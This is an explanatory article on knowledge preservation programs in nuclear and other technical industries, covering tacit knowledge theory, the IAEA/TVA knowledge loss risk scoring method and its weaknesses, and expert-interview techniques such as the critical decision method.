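# Knowledge preservation programs in industries with aging technical workforces

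## What do knowledge preservation programs try to save?

Knowledge preservation programs are meant to keep an employer able to do specialized technical work after the people who know how to do it retire or leave. Nuclear weapons laboratories, nuclear utilities, space agencies and manufacturers run them, often under the name of knowledge management or knowledge retention. In the nuclear industry, the concern is partly about safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear technology, started its own program after its member states passed a resolution in 2002, according to its *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017).

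When an experienced manager leaves, the files on old jobs stay behind, but the organization loses that person's ability to see that a new problem resembles an old one. A newcomer who can't see the resemblance has no reason to open the file. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory that has also worked on nuclear waste for more than 45 years, is a typical case. Tito Bonano, a senior manager there, counts himself among the experts who have retired or reached retirement age. In Sandia's *Retaining knowledge of nuclear waste management*, his colleague Janette Meacham says that when people bring him a difficult problem, he remembers a similar job from 15 years earlier, explains how the team did it, and warns them about something to watch out for. Large organizations are good at keeping reports, she adds, but the reports don't include that exchange.

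### Explicit knowledge, tacit knowledge and working capability

Explicit knowledge has been written down or recorded, in forms such as drawings, procedures and reports. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can act on but has not put into words, or cannot. *За да има приемственост, в АЕЦ “Козлодуй” дигитален модел управлява ядрените знания*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, describes both kinds at the Kozloduy nuclear plant. Instructions, procedures and training courses contain part of what the plant's specialists know. They learn the rest over years on the job, such as how to read the equipment, how to react when a parameter shifts, and when to take the standard action or look more closely.

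Office-based technical work also involves knowledge that can be lost. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on sharing this knowledge within organizations, lists the reasons behind design decisions, awareness of past failures, team conventions and informal rules of thumb. The paper attributes most failures to share it to experts being too busy to explain and to remote work, which removes the casual conversations in which they used to do so, though people do sometimes hide what they know from colleagues.

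An employer ultimately needs working capability, meaning the ability of its present staff to do a task to the required standard with the tools and materials they have. A factory can keep complete records of a task and still lose this capability when the last person able to do it leaves. In welding, for example, a written procedure gives the metal, the filler wire, the current, the preheating temperature and the speed of travel. A beginner can follow every line of it and still leave a joint full of pores, because a good weld also depends on watching the molten pool and correcting the angle and speed of the torch as the metal heats up. Welding codes therefore require both a proven written procedure and a test piece from each welder, which an inspector bends or X-rays.

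An organization can lose a capability even if its workers keep their skills. If a supplier changes a filler wire or stops making it, even an experienced welder has to work out the job again. US weapons plants had trouble partly for this kind of reason when they tried to resume production of a classified material code-named Fogbank.

### Polanyi and the dispute over "capturing" tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. He knew industry at first hand, and *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) notes that he co-owned several patents. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he wrote that even making cloth and steel depends on "unspecifiable know-how". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he observed that he could ride without being able to tell how he kept his balance, and might even ride perfectly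 well while holding a quite wrong theory of it.

Polanyi's rule for balancing on a bicycle is that, for a given angle of unbalance, the rider must steer into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Someone riding half as fast must therefore turn four times as sharply. Nobody learns to ride from this rule, and Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, gives two reasons. A rule guides action only after the learner has absorbed it well enough to stop paying attention to it, and this one leaves out many other particulars that the rider handles without knowing them.

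The example rests on Polanyi's distinction between two kinds of awareness. A carpenter driving a nail attends to the nail (focal awareness) while relying on the feel of the hammer in the palm (subsidiary awareness). Polanyi held that a person cannot have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once, so a pianist who starts to watch her own fingers stumbles. An expert who breaks a skill into steps for an interviewer is therefore doing something different from exercising it. Polanyi still thought such analysis could be useful. He believed studies of a worker's movements could identify some elements of a skill and help in training, but the learner still had to work out how to combine them. Similarly, he argued that a textbook list of symptoms is of no use to medical students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

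Management writers later took up the term and changed its meaning. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), treated tacit knowledge as something an organization can convert into explicit form, and much corporate practice is based on that reading. Tsoukas rejects it outright, arguing that people cannot capture or convert tacit knowledge and can only display it in what they do, though they can talk about a skilled performance in ways that draw a colleague's attention to features the colleague had missed.

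Recorded interviews with retiring experts have little chance of saving knowledge that no one can put into words, but the term "tacit knowledge" also covers what people simply have not put into words. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (2004) draws this distinction and argues that only part of tacit knowledge, typically physical skill, is impossible to put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, a scheme that *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) presents alongside Polanyi's. Relational knowledge is what people could tell but, for social or practical reasons, have not told. Somatic knowledge lies in the body, and collective knowledge comes from living among the people who share it.

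Bonano's warning about an old project looks like relational knowledge. He can state it in a sentence once somebody brings him the right problem, but an interviewer would have to think of the question years ahead. The welder's control of the molten pool is largely somatic, and a recording of it will at best show an apprentice what to practice. How much a program can save by recording depends on the mix of relational and somatic knowledge in the job, which probably differs a good deal between, say, licensing a waste repository and machining a weapon part.

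### The means that programs use

A program usually starts by ranking the posts at risk. Managers score how likely each holder is to leave and how badly the organization would suffer without their knowledge. At Kozloduy, the ranking covers experts in key posts and everyone due to retire within two years. Interviewers then question the people ranked highest, often on video. At the Kansas City plant, which makes arming devices, microcircuits and other small parts for US nuclear weapons, staff record processes that experts invented or streamlined. They try to capture what the engineer Michelle Maurer called the "nuances" of the work in Route Fifty's *Kansas City nuclear facility captures expert know-how* (2004).

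Archiving keeps the drawings, reports and recordings themselves. It takes ongoing work because media decay and software disappears, and the IAEA warns that moving records to new formats can be expensive and risky. Databases make the material searchable, and some hold "lessons learned", short accounts of what went right or wrong on a project, written to help later ones.

Other means rely on people working together. In mentoring, a novice does real work beside an expert for months or years. Some employers bring retirees back as consultants or teachers, which delays the loss of their knowledge but trains no successor unless someone is learning from them. An organization can also keep doing the work, in small quantities or as an exercise, so that its staff stay in practice, although the expense is hard to justify when nobody needs the product.

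### Why the problem comes in waves

Many technical employers hire in bulk when a reactor program, an arms build-up or a space project begins, and stop when it ends. Because most of these recruits are in their twenties, they also reach retirement age within a few years of one another, whereas even hiring would make retirements steady and manageable. For example, if a plant hired 200 engineers aged 25 between 1975 and 1985 and almost nobody else until 2010, those engineers would turn 65 between 2015 and 2025. When they began to leave, their most experienced successors would have worked there for five years.

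Five years may be too little time to prepare a replacement. At Kansas City in 2004, 34 percent of the workers were 50 or older, and some critical skills had taken five to ten years to learn on the job. By that measure, Kozloduy's two-year horizon is long enough to hand work over to a colleague who already knows most of it, but far too short to train a newcomer. Preventing the gap would have required hiring a decade earlier, when the veterans were still in their jobs and the need was easy to miss.

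A hiring gap also interrupts the usual way experts pass on tacit knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) treats the relationship between novice and expert as a kind of trade. Novices cannot sign an enforceable contract to pay the expert from their future earnings, so they offer their labor instead, doing useful work alongside the expert as they learn. This trade stops when an employer has no junior posts, and it would also stop if a machine took over the junior work. Mid-career staff also do much of the everyday teaching. T&D World's *Addressing the Utility Workforce Crisis*, a trade-press article on US utilities, describes their departure as leaving a gap in mentoring and training.

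The available figures agree on the direction, though they measure different things:

- A Los Alamos study that the IAEA cites projected that the US nuclear industry would have to hire 63,000 operating staff by 2030, on the assumption that it built enough plants to keep its market share. Of these, 44,000 would replace retirees, a number equal to almost four fifths of the 56,000 people in the industry in 2006. The building assumption was optimistic, but it matters less for the replacements, who depend mainly on the ages of people already in post.
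- In advanced economies there are 2.4 energy workers close to retirement for every one under 25, according to International Energy Agency figures in POWER's *Bridging the Gap*. The same article puts retirements at 1.7 per new entrant in nuclear professions and 1.4 in grid professions.
- More than half of US utility workers are 45 or older, and between a third and a half of those older workers will be eligible to retire within five to ten years, by T&amp;D World's account.

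Workers who are eligible to retire do not always leave, and some people in the field are not worried about retirements. *DOE fixture Owendoff not worried about federal brain drain on cleanup* (Barber, 2025) reports that Jim Owendoff, a US Department of Energy executive about to retire after some 50 years in government, was not worried about the supply of managers for nuclear cleanup. He was talking about managers, though, who are presumably easier to recruit from elsewhere than people with a skill that only one plant uses. Some knowledge can also be lost without harm. The IAEA notes that knowledge that was once critical may no longer matter after a change of technology, and a program that tried to save everything would use scarce expert time on equipment about to be scrapped.

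### Four kinds of evidence

A program can claim success in four different senses, and each needs its own check.

| Evidence | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recorded the knowledge | Count the interviews, videos and documents | Whether anyone opens them |
| People consulted the record | Read the access logs; ask users what they looked for | Whether they understood it |
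| People learned from it | Test novices who had the material against novices who did not | Whether they can do the job under real conditions |
| People could then do the work | Have present staff do the task without the expert, and inspect the result | Whether the program was the reason |

A good result in one row does not guarantee a good result in the next, just as a language student can get full marks on a vocabulary test and still struggle in conversation. An organization also does not need all four. A workshop with a healthy apprenticeship may be fully capable even if it has recorded almost nothing.

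Programs' accounts of their own work focus mostly on recording. Sandia National Laboratories also reports use, with 180 employees making about 2,000 visits to its archive of recorded sessions in an average month, or roughly eleven each. This figure does not distinguish a new engineer working through a two-hour interview from someone fetching a slide, and the laboratory gives no measure of whether new employees got up to speed faster, which was the purpose. Kozloduy's system stores mentors' comments and assessments of each trainee, which are closer to evidence of learning, but the newspaper account includes no results. The IAEA has carried out more than forty peer-review visits since 2005, but these assess the maturity of an organization's knowledge management more than what its staff can do.

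Programs probably stop at the record mostly for practical reasons. A team can finish thirty interviews within a budget year and count them. A test of learning needs a comparison group, and few plants have enough novices in one specialty to form one. A test of performance needs a real task, which may not come up for decades. Sandia, for example, wants its archive to support the licensing of a permanent waste repository, but the federal government had not yet begun that work when the laboratory described the project. The test also has to take place without the expert, because staff who can ask for help don't show what they could do alone. Few managers will run such a test while the expert still works there, although a poor result would be easiest to fix then.

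## How does an organization decide whose knowledge is at risk?

A plant with several thousand employees cannot interview and shadow everyone who is about to leave, so its managers must first choose whose knowledge to preserve. Many nuclear operators rank their posts with a scoring method called a knowledge loss risk assessment. The method comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government-owned power company, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spread it to other countries. The IAEA was still teaching it in October 2023, when Cairns and Sbaffoni led an hour-long exercise on it at a training school (*NKM Knowledge Loss Risk Assessment (Practice)*, 2023).

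### From the Tennessee Valley Authority to the IAEA

TVA largely caused its own retirement problem by offering people incentives to retire and hiring very few beginners. Its workforce fell from 53,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,400 in 2006, according to Kosilov (2011), in *Case Study on Knowledge Loss Risk Assessment*. By the late 1990s the average employee was 48, and the average retirement age was 56. Nextgov's *Knowledge retention helps agencies retain employees' expertise* (2009) reports that about 4,000 people, 30 percent of the workforce, could then have retired within five years.

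People who can retire often stay on, so TVA asked its employees when they planned to leave. Only about 40 percent of the 13,000 employees answered the first questionnaire, CNNMoney (2006) reported. TVA then campaigned to convince them that their answers were not binding, and the response rate rose to 80 percent in the second year and later to almost 100 percent. TVA converted each person's planned departure date into a score from 1 to 5 and multiplied it by a manager's score, also from 1 to 5, for how essential the person's knowledge was. Its nuclear group adopted the method in 2000, and the other groups, including coal and hydroelectric power, had it by 2003.

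The IAEA published the method in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006). Ed Boyles, a TVA manager who had helped develop it, later described it with three IAEA specialists and a consultant in the journal article *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations* (Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues, 2009). The IAEA's 2017 guide keeps the core of the method and adds an assessment of whole departments.

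### Scoring each post

These are the two scales in the 2017 guide, slightly shortened. The IAEA calls the first the attrition risk factor and the second the position risk factor.

| Score | When the holder will probably leave | How hard the knowledge is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Critical, unique, undocumented and specific to the site; possible serious effects on safety or reliability; 3–5 years of training and experience; no replacement ready |
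| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical; limited duplication at other plants, some documentation, or both; 2–4 years of focused training and experience |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year from now | Important and systematized; documented, known to others on site, or both; recruits generally available and trainable in 1–2 years |
| 2 | Fifth calendar year from now | Procedural or not mission critical; clear, current procedures; effective training that takes less than 1 year |
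| 1 | Sixth calendar year from now, or later | Common; outside recruits readily available and in need of little extra training |

The product of the two scores, the total risk factor, runs from 1 to 25 and falls into one of four bands.

| Total | Band | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | High priority | Act immediately: draw up a replacement plan with due dates, including a knowledge retention plan and training or shadowing beside the present holder |
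| 16–19 | Priority | Make a staffing plan that settles how and when to replace the holder |
| 10–15 | High importance | Look ahead to how the post will be filled and the work covered |
| 1–9 | Important | Recognize what the post does and decide whether it needs a replacement |

The bands are less finely graded than they look. Because both ratings are whole numbers up to 5, only 4 × 4 falls in the second band (16 to 19), and only 5 × 5, 5 × 4 and 4 × 5 reach the top band.

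Both scores depend on what people choose to report. In *Succession Planning*, TVA's Office of the Inspector General recommended that the company explain to employees why their retirement dates mattered and how it used them, and management agreed. The position score depends on a manager's judgment, and Boyles and colleagues found that managers tend to give high scores to their best performers. But even a first-rate engineer should score low if their colleagues could all do the same job. The IAEA therefore recommends that a plant's managers review the scores together.

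Kosilov uses two TVA specialists to illustrate the distinction. One was an industry expert on electrical cable and the only person at the company who could work out why a cable had failed. The other was an expert on vibration, fatigue and fracture in plant structures, but two peers had most of the same knowledge. Both sat on industry committees, and their résumés would have looked equally impressive. By the criteria in the table, though, the cable specialist would score at or near 5, and the structural specialist probably a point or two lower.

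### Two employees with the same score

Suppose a plant scores two employees, Ruth and Viktor. Ruth schedules deliveries of spare parts and retires in eight months, so her attrition score is 5. Her procedures are up to date and a recruit could learn the job in two months, so her position score is 2. Viktor is the only person who can diagnose faults in the plant's original turbine controls. He has never written down how he does it, and a successor would need about four years to learn, so his position score is 5. He expects to leave in the fifth calendar year from now, so his attrition score is 2.

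Ruth scores 5 × 2 = 10 and Viktor scores 2 × 5 = 10, which puts both in the band that calls for looking ahead. That is about right for Ruth, since her manager can advertise the job in the spring and arrange a short overlap. Viktor's manager has almost no time to spare, because the four years of training will take nearly all the time Viktor has left. If the manager waits until Viktor's total reaches the top band, Viktor's attrition score will be 4 and he will be two or three years from leaving, too late to finish training anyone. A delay would also do more harm in Viktor's case, because nobody could stand in for him, while Ruth's colleagues could follow her procedures for a few weeks.

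Ruth and Viktor tie only because of how the scales are numbered. The scores are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities, as if a 4 were twice as bad as a 2 rather than just worse. If the top of the position scale were numbered 6 instead of 5, neither job would change, but Viktor would score 12 and move ahead of Ruth.

As a partial remedy, the IAEA advises a retention plan for anyone with a position score of 5, whatever their total score, because such people may leave their positions without warning through promotion, transfer or resignation. Under this rule, Viktor gets a plan immediately and Ruth does not.

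TVA's figures show how much that exception matters. Kosilov reports how many posts had each pair of scores in 2007, when the highest attrition score meant leaving within two years.

| Position score | Attrition 5 | Attrition 4 | Attrition 3 | Attrition 2 | Attrition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 3 | 34 | 41 | 27 | 226 |
| 3 | 141 | 468 | 491 | 473 | 5,059 |
| 2 | 65 | 197 | 210 | 180 | 2,724 |
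| 1 | 29 | 75 | 81 | 69 | 1,175 |

Of roughly 11,800 posts, only 12 scored 20 or more. Managers had rated 48 people as holding unique knowledge, but only nine of them were in those 12 posts. Another 30 of the 48 were years from leaving, so they scored 1 × 5 = 5, the same as 29 people with common skills who were about to leave. Sixty-five posts had the same two scores as Ruth's, and three had the same two as Viktor's. With the exception for everyone rated as holding unique knowledge, the number of people who need a retention plan rises from 12 to 51, which is still manageable for a company of that size.

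The same grid shows why asking about plans helped. About 22 percent of these employees expected to leave within five years, while one third could retire in that time, according to TVA personnel records from about the same period cited by the TVA Office of the Inspector General.

### Finding out what the person knows, and choosing a response

The second step begins with an inventory. A trained interviewer, or the employee alone with a questionnaire, lists the knowledge the plant would miss. The questions in the IAEA's guide range from general ones, such as what the employee would tell a replacement with only one day left, to specific ones, such as where spare parts are kept or who the useful contacts are. A final group covers pattern recognition, including warning signs a beginner would overlook and odd noises that turn out to be harmless. For each item, the employee notes whether anyone has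 written it down, who else knows it, how long it takes to learn and what would happen if nobody knew it.

At this stage the guide tells employees to leave out the details of how they do things. This produces a list of what to preserve, and the organization still has to collect the knowledge itself later. Even the list may be incomplete, because Boyles and colleagues note that some critical steps are so ingrained that the expert does not recognize them as critical. The self-completed version takes less of the expert's time but leaves nobody else to notice an omission, and Boyles and colleagues suggest that a manager follow up on it.

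Managers then decide how bad each loss would be and what to do about it. They can record the knowledge, hire or train a successor, bring in a contractor, share an expert with another site, replace the equipment, or stop doing the task. The last two remove the need for the knowledge, and a program built around interviews could easily miss them. According to Kosilov, one of TVA's lessons was that managers have more options than they usually consider.

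The guide includes a sample plan, dated November 2004, for a mechanical engineer at TVA's Sequoyah plant. He analyzed stresses in piping with T-Pipe, a program that only Sequoyah used. He scored 5 for attrition and 4 for position, which multiply to 20. A colleague was to succeed him, with a second person as backup. The successor would take an outside course in piping analysis, learn T-Pipe beside the incumbent, carry out a trial task and qualify by September 2005. The incumbent would assemble a library of handbooks and criteria by July 2005. The trial task comes close to testing whether the successor could do the job, although the incumbent was to direct it. The ten-month timetable looks tight. According to the plan, a graduate could become proficient in about six months but would need two years on the job to answer urgent questions quickly.

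The third step is a periodic review, preferably annual, in which managers check the old plans, update the scores and look for new risks. In 2009, Boyles and colleagues wanted the review to include measures of safety and human performance, and to check whether each plan had met its goals. The 2017 guide's sample indicators are mostly counts, including counts of interviews, experience reports, succession plans and database visits. Its example of a success criterion is that the plant fulfills more than 80 percent of its retention plans, a target the plant could meet and still be unable to do the work.

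### Knowledge that nobody has

Individual scores miss skills that no one in the department has, so the IAEA added a separate assessment in 2017 to find these gaps. Managers list the competences each process needs, count the people who have them and project both figures forward. In the guide's example, a simulator unit with five employees needs three people competent in instrumentation and control and has none, which is a serious shortage. One of the five is due to move to another job within six months, and the unit will lose that person's knowledge of turbines, electrical systems and licensing just as it would through a retirement.

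### How other plants changed the method

Several operators changed the scoring in ways that suggest they had found it inadequate. The South Ukraine nuclear plant concluded that critical posts and people with critical knowledge need separate scores. A shift supervisor may hold a vital post that several trained colleagues could fill, while a little-known technician may be the only person who understands one system. Palo Verde, a large plant in Arizona, rates how unique and how critical each person's knowledge is, so it also identifies experts who are nowhere near retirement. The Czech company ČEZ adds a score for whether the knowledge will be useful in future.

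At Kozloduy, software combines 0-to-10 ratings for departure, position and personal expertise into a risk score between 1 and 100 percent. In one sample screen, a metrologist scores 89.82 and a nuclear safety expert 83.62. The decimals don't make the underlying ratings more reliable, so managers would be unwise to treat the metrologist as clearly more urgent. The plant's four color-coded zones are a more sensible way to read the scores. Of the 225 employees the plant had checked by 2016, 58 needed some action and five needed it urgently.

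Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, made the assessment part of its formal engineering rules. Its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) contains a matrix with the same two factors, position and attrition, and a procedure for monitoring the risks. It also has a section on knowledge loss at external suppliers, which matters because a plant may depend on knowledge that none of its own employees has ever held. Engineers must follow the standard, which gives the program some protection against lapsing when its champion leaves, but the standard is not evidence that the procedure works.

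The assessment at South Ukraine raised less concern about reactor operators than about the technical support departments. Operators had reserve staff, well-defined procedures and systematic training. The instrumentation and electrical departments, with 1,170 employees between them, had 28 key experts and too few clear procedures. TVA likewise found the greatest risk in specialized technical posts that involve problem-solving. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a plant that assesses only its most senior or most visibly safety-critical jobs will miss much of the knowledge it could lose.

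### Does the method work?

The IAEA states that the method has proved itself in nuclear power plants, and cites its adoption as part of the evidence. TVA used the assessment at all three of its nuclear plants, and organizations including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Canadian operator Bruce Power studied it as a benchmark. Adoption shows that managers find the method usable and perhaps persuasive, but it is little evidence of whether plants with high-scoring experts lost less knowledge as a result of using it.

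The IAEA also reviews plants through peer visits called Knowledge Management Assist Visits. Early hosts included Krško in Slovenia, Paks in Hungary and Zaporozhe in Ukraine, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators took part in some visits. Plant managers told the visitors that they wanted specific tools and often did not know how to begin, which the 2006 guidance was meant to address. At South Ukraine, a visit led to a meeting with senior managers, whose support the project badly needed. The visits therefore seem useful as practical advice, but they are weaker evidence that knowledge is being passed on, since a plant could presumably raise its maturity score by writing a strategy and appointing a knowledge manager before any successor had learned anything.

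The visits supplied examples of good practice for the 2017 guide, so its five case studies are a selection of promising programs. Even so, most of the reported results are counts. The Russian nuclear corporation Rosatom identified more than 300 holders of critical knowledge in five research organizations and produced nine pilot multimedia modules. In a related project, its machine-building division chose more than 100 successors, but the account gives no figures for what they could do afterwards. That project also aimed to lower the average age of the staff, which is a doubtful measure of success because the average falls fastest when veterans leave.

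Only the Palo Verde case study links the method to later performance. The plant had been performing poorly and was under regulatory pressure when it began the assessments in 2008 and 2009. By 2013 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US industry's own evaluator, had rated it "excellent". The case study reports that employees believed the assessments and action plans had helped. They may well have helped, but a plant in trouble usually changes many things at once, and the case study doesn't compare Palo Verde with a similar plant that lacked the program. The risk scores don't settle the question either. The number of high-risk employees rose from 10 in 2009 to 36 in 2010, then fell to 20 by 2013. Expertise can hardly have become that much scarcer in one year, so managers probably rated people differently, which could also explain the later fall.

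Kosilov reports 74 percent turnover in TVA's nuclear group since 1999, yet the company kept its reactors running and brought another, Browns Ferry 1, back into service in 2007. It could not have done that if it had lost its essential knowledge. But TVA was also recruiting heavily and training the newcomers, and Kosilov calls a steady supply of new workers the key to success. Managers may have learned from the assessment where to put those recruits, or they may have known already.

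The method's defenders, who are mostly its developers, have two replies. The first is that any weakness lies in the execution. Boyles and colleagues call implementation "often the weak link", and the IAEA repeats the point eight years later. TVA's own experience supports this: around 2006, some six years after the nuclear group started, the TVA Office of the Inspector General was still urging the company to complete its Knowledge Retention Initiative. But this reply can excuse any bad result. The second is that the assessment was meant to be used alongside hiring, training and succession planning. This is reasonable, and it lowers the standard the method has to meet, because the ranking then only has to direct interviewers and apprentices to the right people.

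A plant could use its own records to check whether its risk scores identified the right people. It would list everyone who has left in the past five years, look up their scores from the start of that period, and ask their departments which losses had caused delays, errors or expensive calls to retirees. If the problems came mainly from losing people with high scores and no retention plan, the result would support the method's reputation. If they came from losing people ranked near the bottom, managers had been misjudging who was hard to replace. None of the five case studies reports such a check, although it would cost far less than the interviews.

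## Can interviews draw out what experts know, and do novices learn from the result?

Asking experts to explain how they do a task works badly, because with practice the steps become automatic and people stop noticing the ones they no longer have to think about. An experienced driver explaining how to change lanes will mention the indicator and the gap in the traffic, but may well leave out the glance over the shoulder.

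Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of interview and observation methods for finding these missing steps and the cues, judgments and decisions behind skilled work. Most of the evidence on whether it works comes from surgery, where several people can do the same operation and researchers can compare experts' accounts.

### What experts leave out

For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), Sullivan, Yates and colleagues filmed three experts at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed the same experts, who described the operation first freely and then in response to cognitive task analysis questions. As a benchmark for these accounts, the researchers also analyzed the operation with three other surgeons and compiled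 a master list of 46 steps.

While teaching, the experts left out an average of 10 of the 14 listed points of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. They explained how to carry out an average of only 3.6 of the 27 actions. In the interviews, they described 44 percent of the 46 steps unprompted, and prompting raised this to 66 percent.

The prompts therefore recovered about 11 of the 26 steps that the experts had first missed, but a third of the operation was still missing. These figures may overstate how well the interviews worked, because the master list contains only steps that surgeons put into words. Any step that all of them had stopped noticing is missing from it. The figures could also understate the result, because surgeons differ in how they work, and an expert who doesn't use a step that colleagues listed would seem to have forgotten it.

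Three people and one operation are too few to give a general rate of omission, but the figure has been repeated elsewhere. In *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a review of 80 studies, Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022) write that experts may leave out up to 70 percent of the components and decision steps in a task. They cite a study of cricothyrotomy teaching, apparently this one. The number is best treated as an illustration. The finding that experts omit a good deal without meaning to has better support, since Sullivan and colleagues were confirming earlier research.

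The usual remedy is to interview several experts and combine their accounts. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (2021), reviewed 12 studies of training built on CTA. Seven described how the designers gathered the experts' knowledge, and in all seven the designers interviewed more than one expert. In three, they then used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts comment on a draft over several rounds until they agree.

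If each prompted expert misses a third of the steps at random, three experts together will miss only about one step in 27, or about two of the 46. In practice they will miss more, because the steps that one surgeon does automatically are probably automatic for the others too.

A plant often cannot use this remedy. Viktor, the imaginary turbine-controls specialist from the previous section, has no colleague who could describe the third of his job that he forgets to mention, and no one could draw up a master list to show that it was missing.

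### The critical decision method

Of the 80 studies that Swaby and colleagues reviewed, 36 used the critical decision method (CDM), an interview that goes through one difficult real incident several times with set questions. The psychologist Gary Klein and his coworkers developed it in the 1980s while studying how fire commanders make decisions. Klein and MacGregor described it in a 1988 report for the US Army, *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*. In 1989, Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor published the journal article that later users usually cite. Researchers have since used the method well beyond firefighting, for instance with programmers who are expert at debugging complex computer systems (*A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development*).

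The method rests on a theory of why experts find their own decisions hard to explain. Klein's fire commanders seldom had time to list their options, score each one and pick the best, as textbook models of decision-making assume. Instead, they recognized a situation as a familiar type and so had a sense of what they could achieve, what to watch for and what to do first. If they had time, they imagined carrying out the action, and if it seemed likely to fail, they changed it or moved on to the next one. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. If the theory is right, an interviewer who asks a commander why he preferred one option to another is asking him to describe a comparison he never made.

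The interviewer also needs the right expert. Klein and MacGregor warn that the most skilled people may be too busy to take part, that those who dislike talking may decline, and that organizations tend to judge expertise by rank or years of service. Junior staff are easier to reach, so a program that interviews whoever is free may record second-rate practice.

The interview varies with the time available and the client's needs, but its core stages stay the same. One of the firefighting cases shows how they build on each other. A rescue commander had to bring an unconscious woman down from an overpass. He first thought of the usual harness but realized it would not work. He then rejected a second standard piece of equipment, thought of using a ladder belt, went through the rescue in his mind and ordered it. The options he considered come from the report, but the interview answers below are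 invented to illustrate the technique.

1. **Choosing the incident.** The interviewer asks for a recent case, usually from the past three months, in which experience mattered and a less experienced person might have failed. Mistakes also make good cases. A routine rescue would be a poor choice, because the commander's account would mostly repeat the manual.
2. **Telling the story.** The commander describes the incident from beginning to end, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible. At this stage he might say only that the woman was unconscious, so the crew put a ladder belt on her and brought her down. That is accurate and of almost no use to a novice.
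3. **Building the timeline.** The two go back over the incident and work out the order and length of events, often on a map that the commander draws. CDM grew out of an older method, the critical incident technique. In its guide to that technique, AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality recommends recording both physical events, such as alarms, and what the person thought and perceived at the time. Suppose the timeline shows a minute between the commander's arrival and his call for the belt. Something happened in that minute that the story left out.
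4. **Probing cues and alternatives.** The interviewer asks what he noticed, what he was trying to achieve and what else he could have done. Now the two rejected options come out. Suppose he explains that the harness fastens at the front and that the crew would have had to sit the woman up, which might have worsened an injury to her spine.
5. **Asking about novices.** The interviewer asks what a less experienced officer might have done differently and where mistakes are most likely. Suppose he says that a new officer would have started fitting the harness, as the training manual teaches, and found the problem with the woman half lifted.

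The first version of the story contained one action. The final record also contains a cue (how the woman was lying), two options to reject, a reason for rejecting the first, and a mistake beginners might make.

The questions in the fourth and fifth stages look for different kinds of knowledge, as these examples from the firefighting studies show.

| Question about | What it brought out |
|---|---|
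| Cues | The color of the smoke, as a sign of how hot the fire was |
| Causes | How the roof was built, which decided whether a crew could stand on it |
| Changes of goal | The moment a commander realized that he could not put the fire out and had to evacuate the building |
| Similar cases | A billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned, which led a commander to move a crowd back |
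| What might have happened | What the commander expected if he had not acted, and so why he did |

The question about similar cases draws out the kind of comparison that Tito Bonano makes for his colleagues at Sandia.

### How far to trust the accounts

Everything in a CDM record depends on the expert's memory. Klein and MacGregor found that people remembered critical incidents quite well even after a year or more, because the events had been vivid, sometimes with lives at stake, and people had thought about and discussed them since. But an expert who has retold a story many times may remember the polished version better than the event, and a retiree's best cases may be decades old.

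The developers' evidence of accuracy was that experts who saw the finished reports were nearly always pleased with them. Experts can judge well whether a report has events in the right order, but their approval is weaker evidence that it correctly identifies cues they used without being aware of them. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that cues were especially hard to obtain when experts had decided by recognition, and easier when they had been able to deliberate. Interviews therefore reveal least about the most automatic skills, which limits how well they can fill in the omissions described above.

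The results also depend on the judgment of the analyst, who reconstructs the incident from notes and tapes after the interview, decides which moments count as decisions and classifies each one. Klein and MacGregor call this part of their analysis "largely inferential". Two analysts could draw different lessons from the same tape. A program could test this by giving a second analyst the same recording, or by interviewing the expert about the same incident again some months later and comparing the results. These checks would add to the expense of the method, whose developers already describe knowledge elicitation in general as costly and time-consuming.

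Even so, some of the products were useful. Klein's group interviewed paramedics, listed the cues they used to recognize heart attack victims, sometimes before the standard symptoms appeared, and based a training video on the list. In another project, a sponsor dropped a plan to build software that would imitate expert data analysts after reading short case studies of how they worked. That decision probably saved more money than a long archive of interviews would have.

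Most applications of these methods have also involved everyday work. In the review by Swaby and colleagues, 64 studies dealt with routine or typical events, 13 with challenging ones and only three with rare events or anomalies. That focus suits the training of surgeons, who need to do common operations well. For a plant losing a specialist, the bigger concern is the fault that occurs every ten years, and CTA has been used much less for such faults.

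### Concept maps and simulations

To learn how a system fits together, an interviewer can use concept mapping, which works better for this than an incident interview. The expert names the main parts and ideas and joins them with labeled links, showing, for example, that a valve controls a flow, which limits a temperature. The expert can then point out what is missing from the finished diagram, and a new engineer can read it in a few minutes. The diagram does not show how the expert would act if half the instruments gave odd readings.

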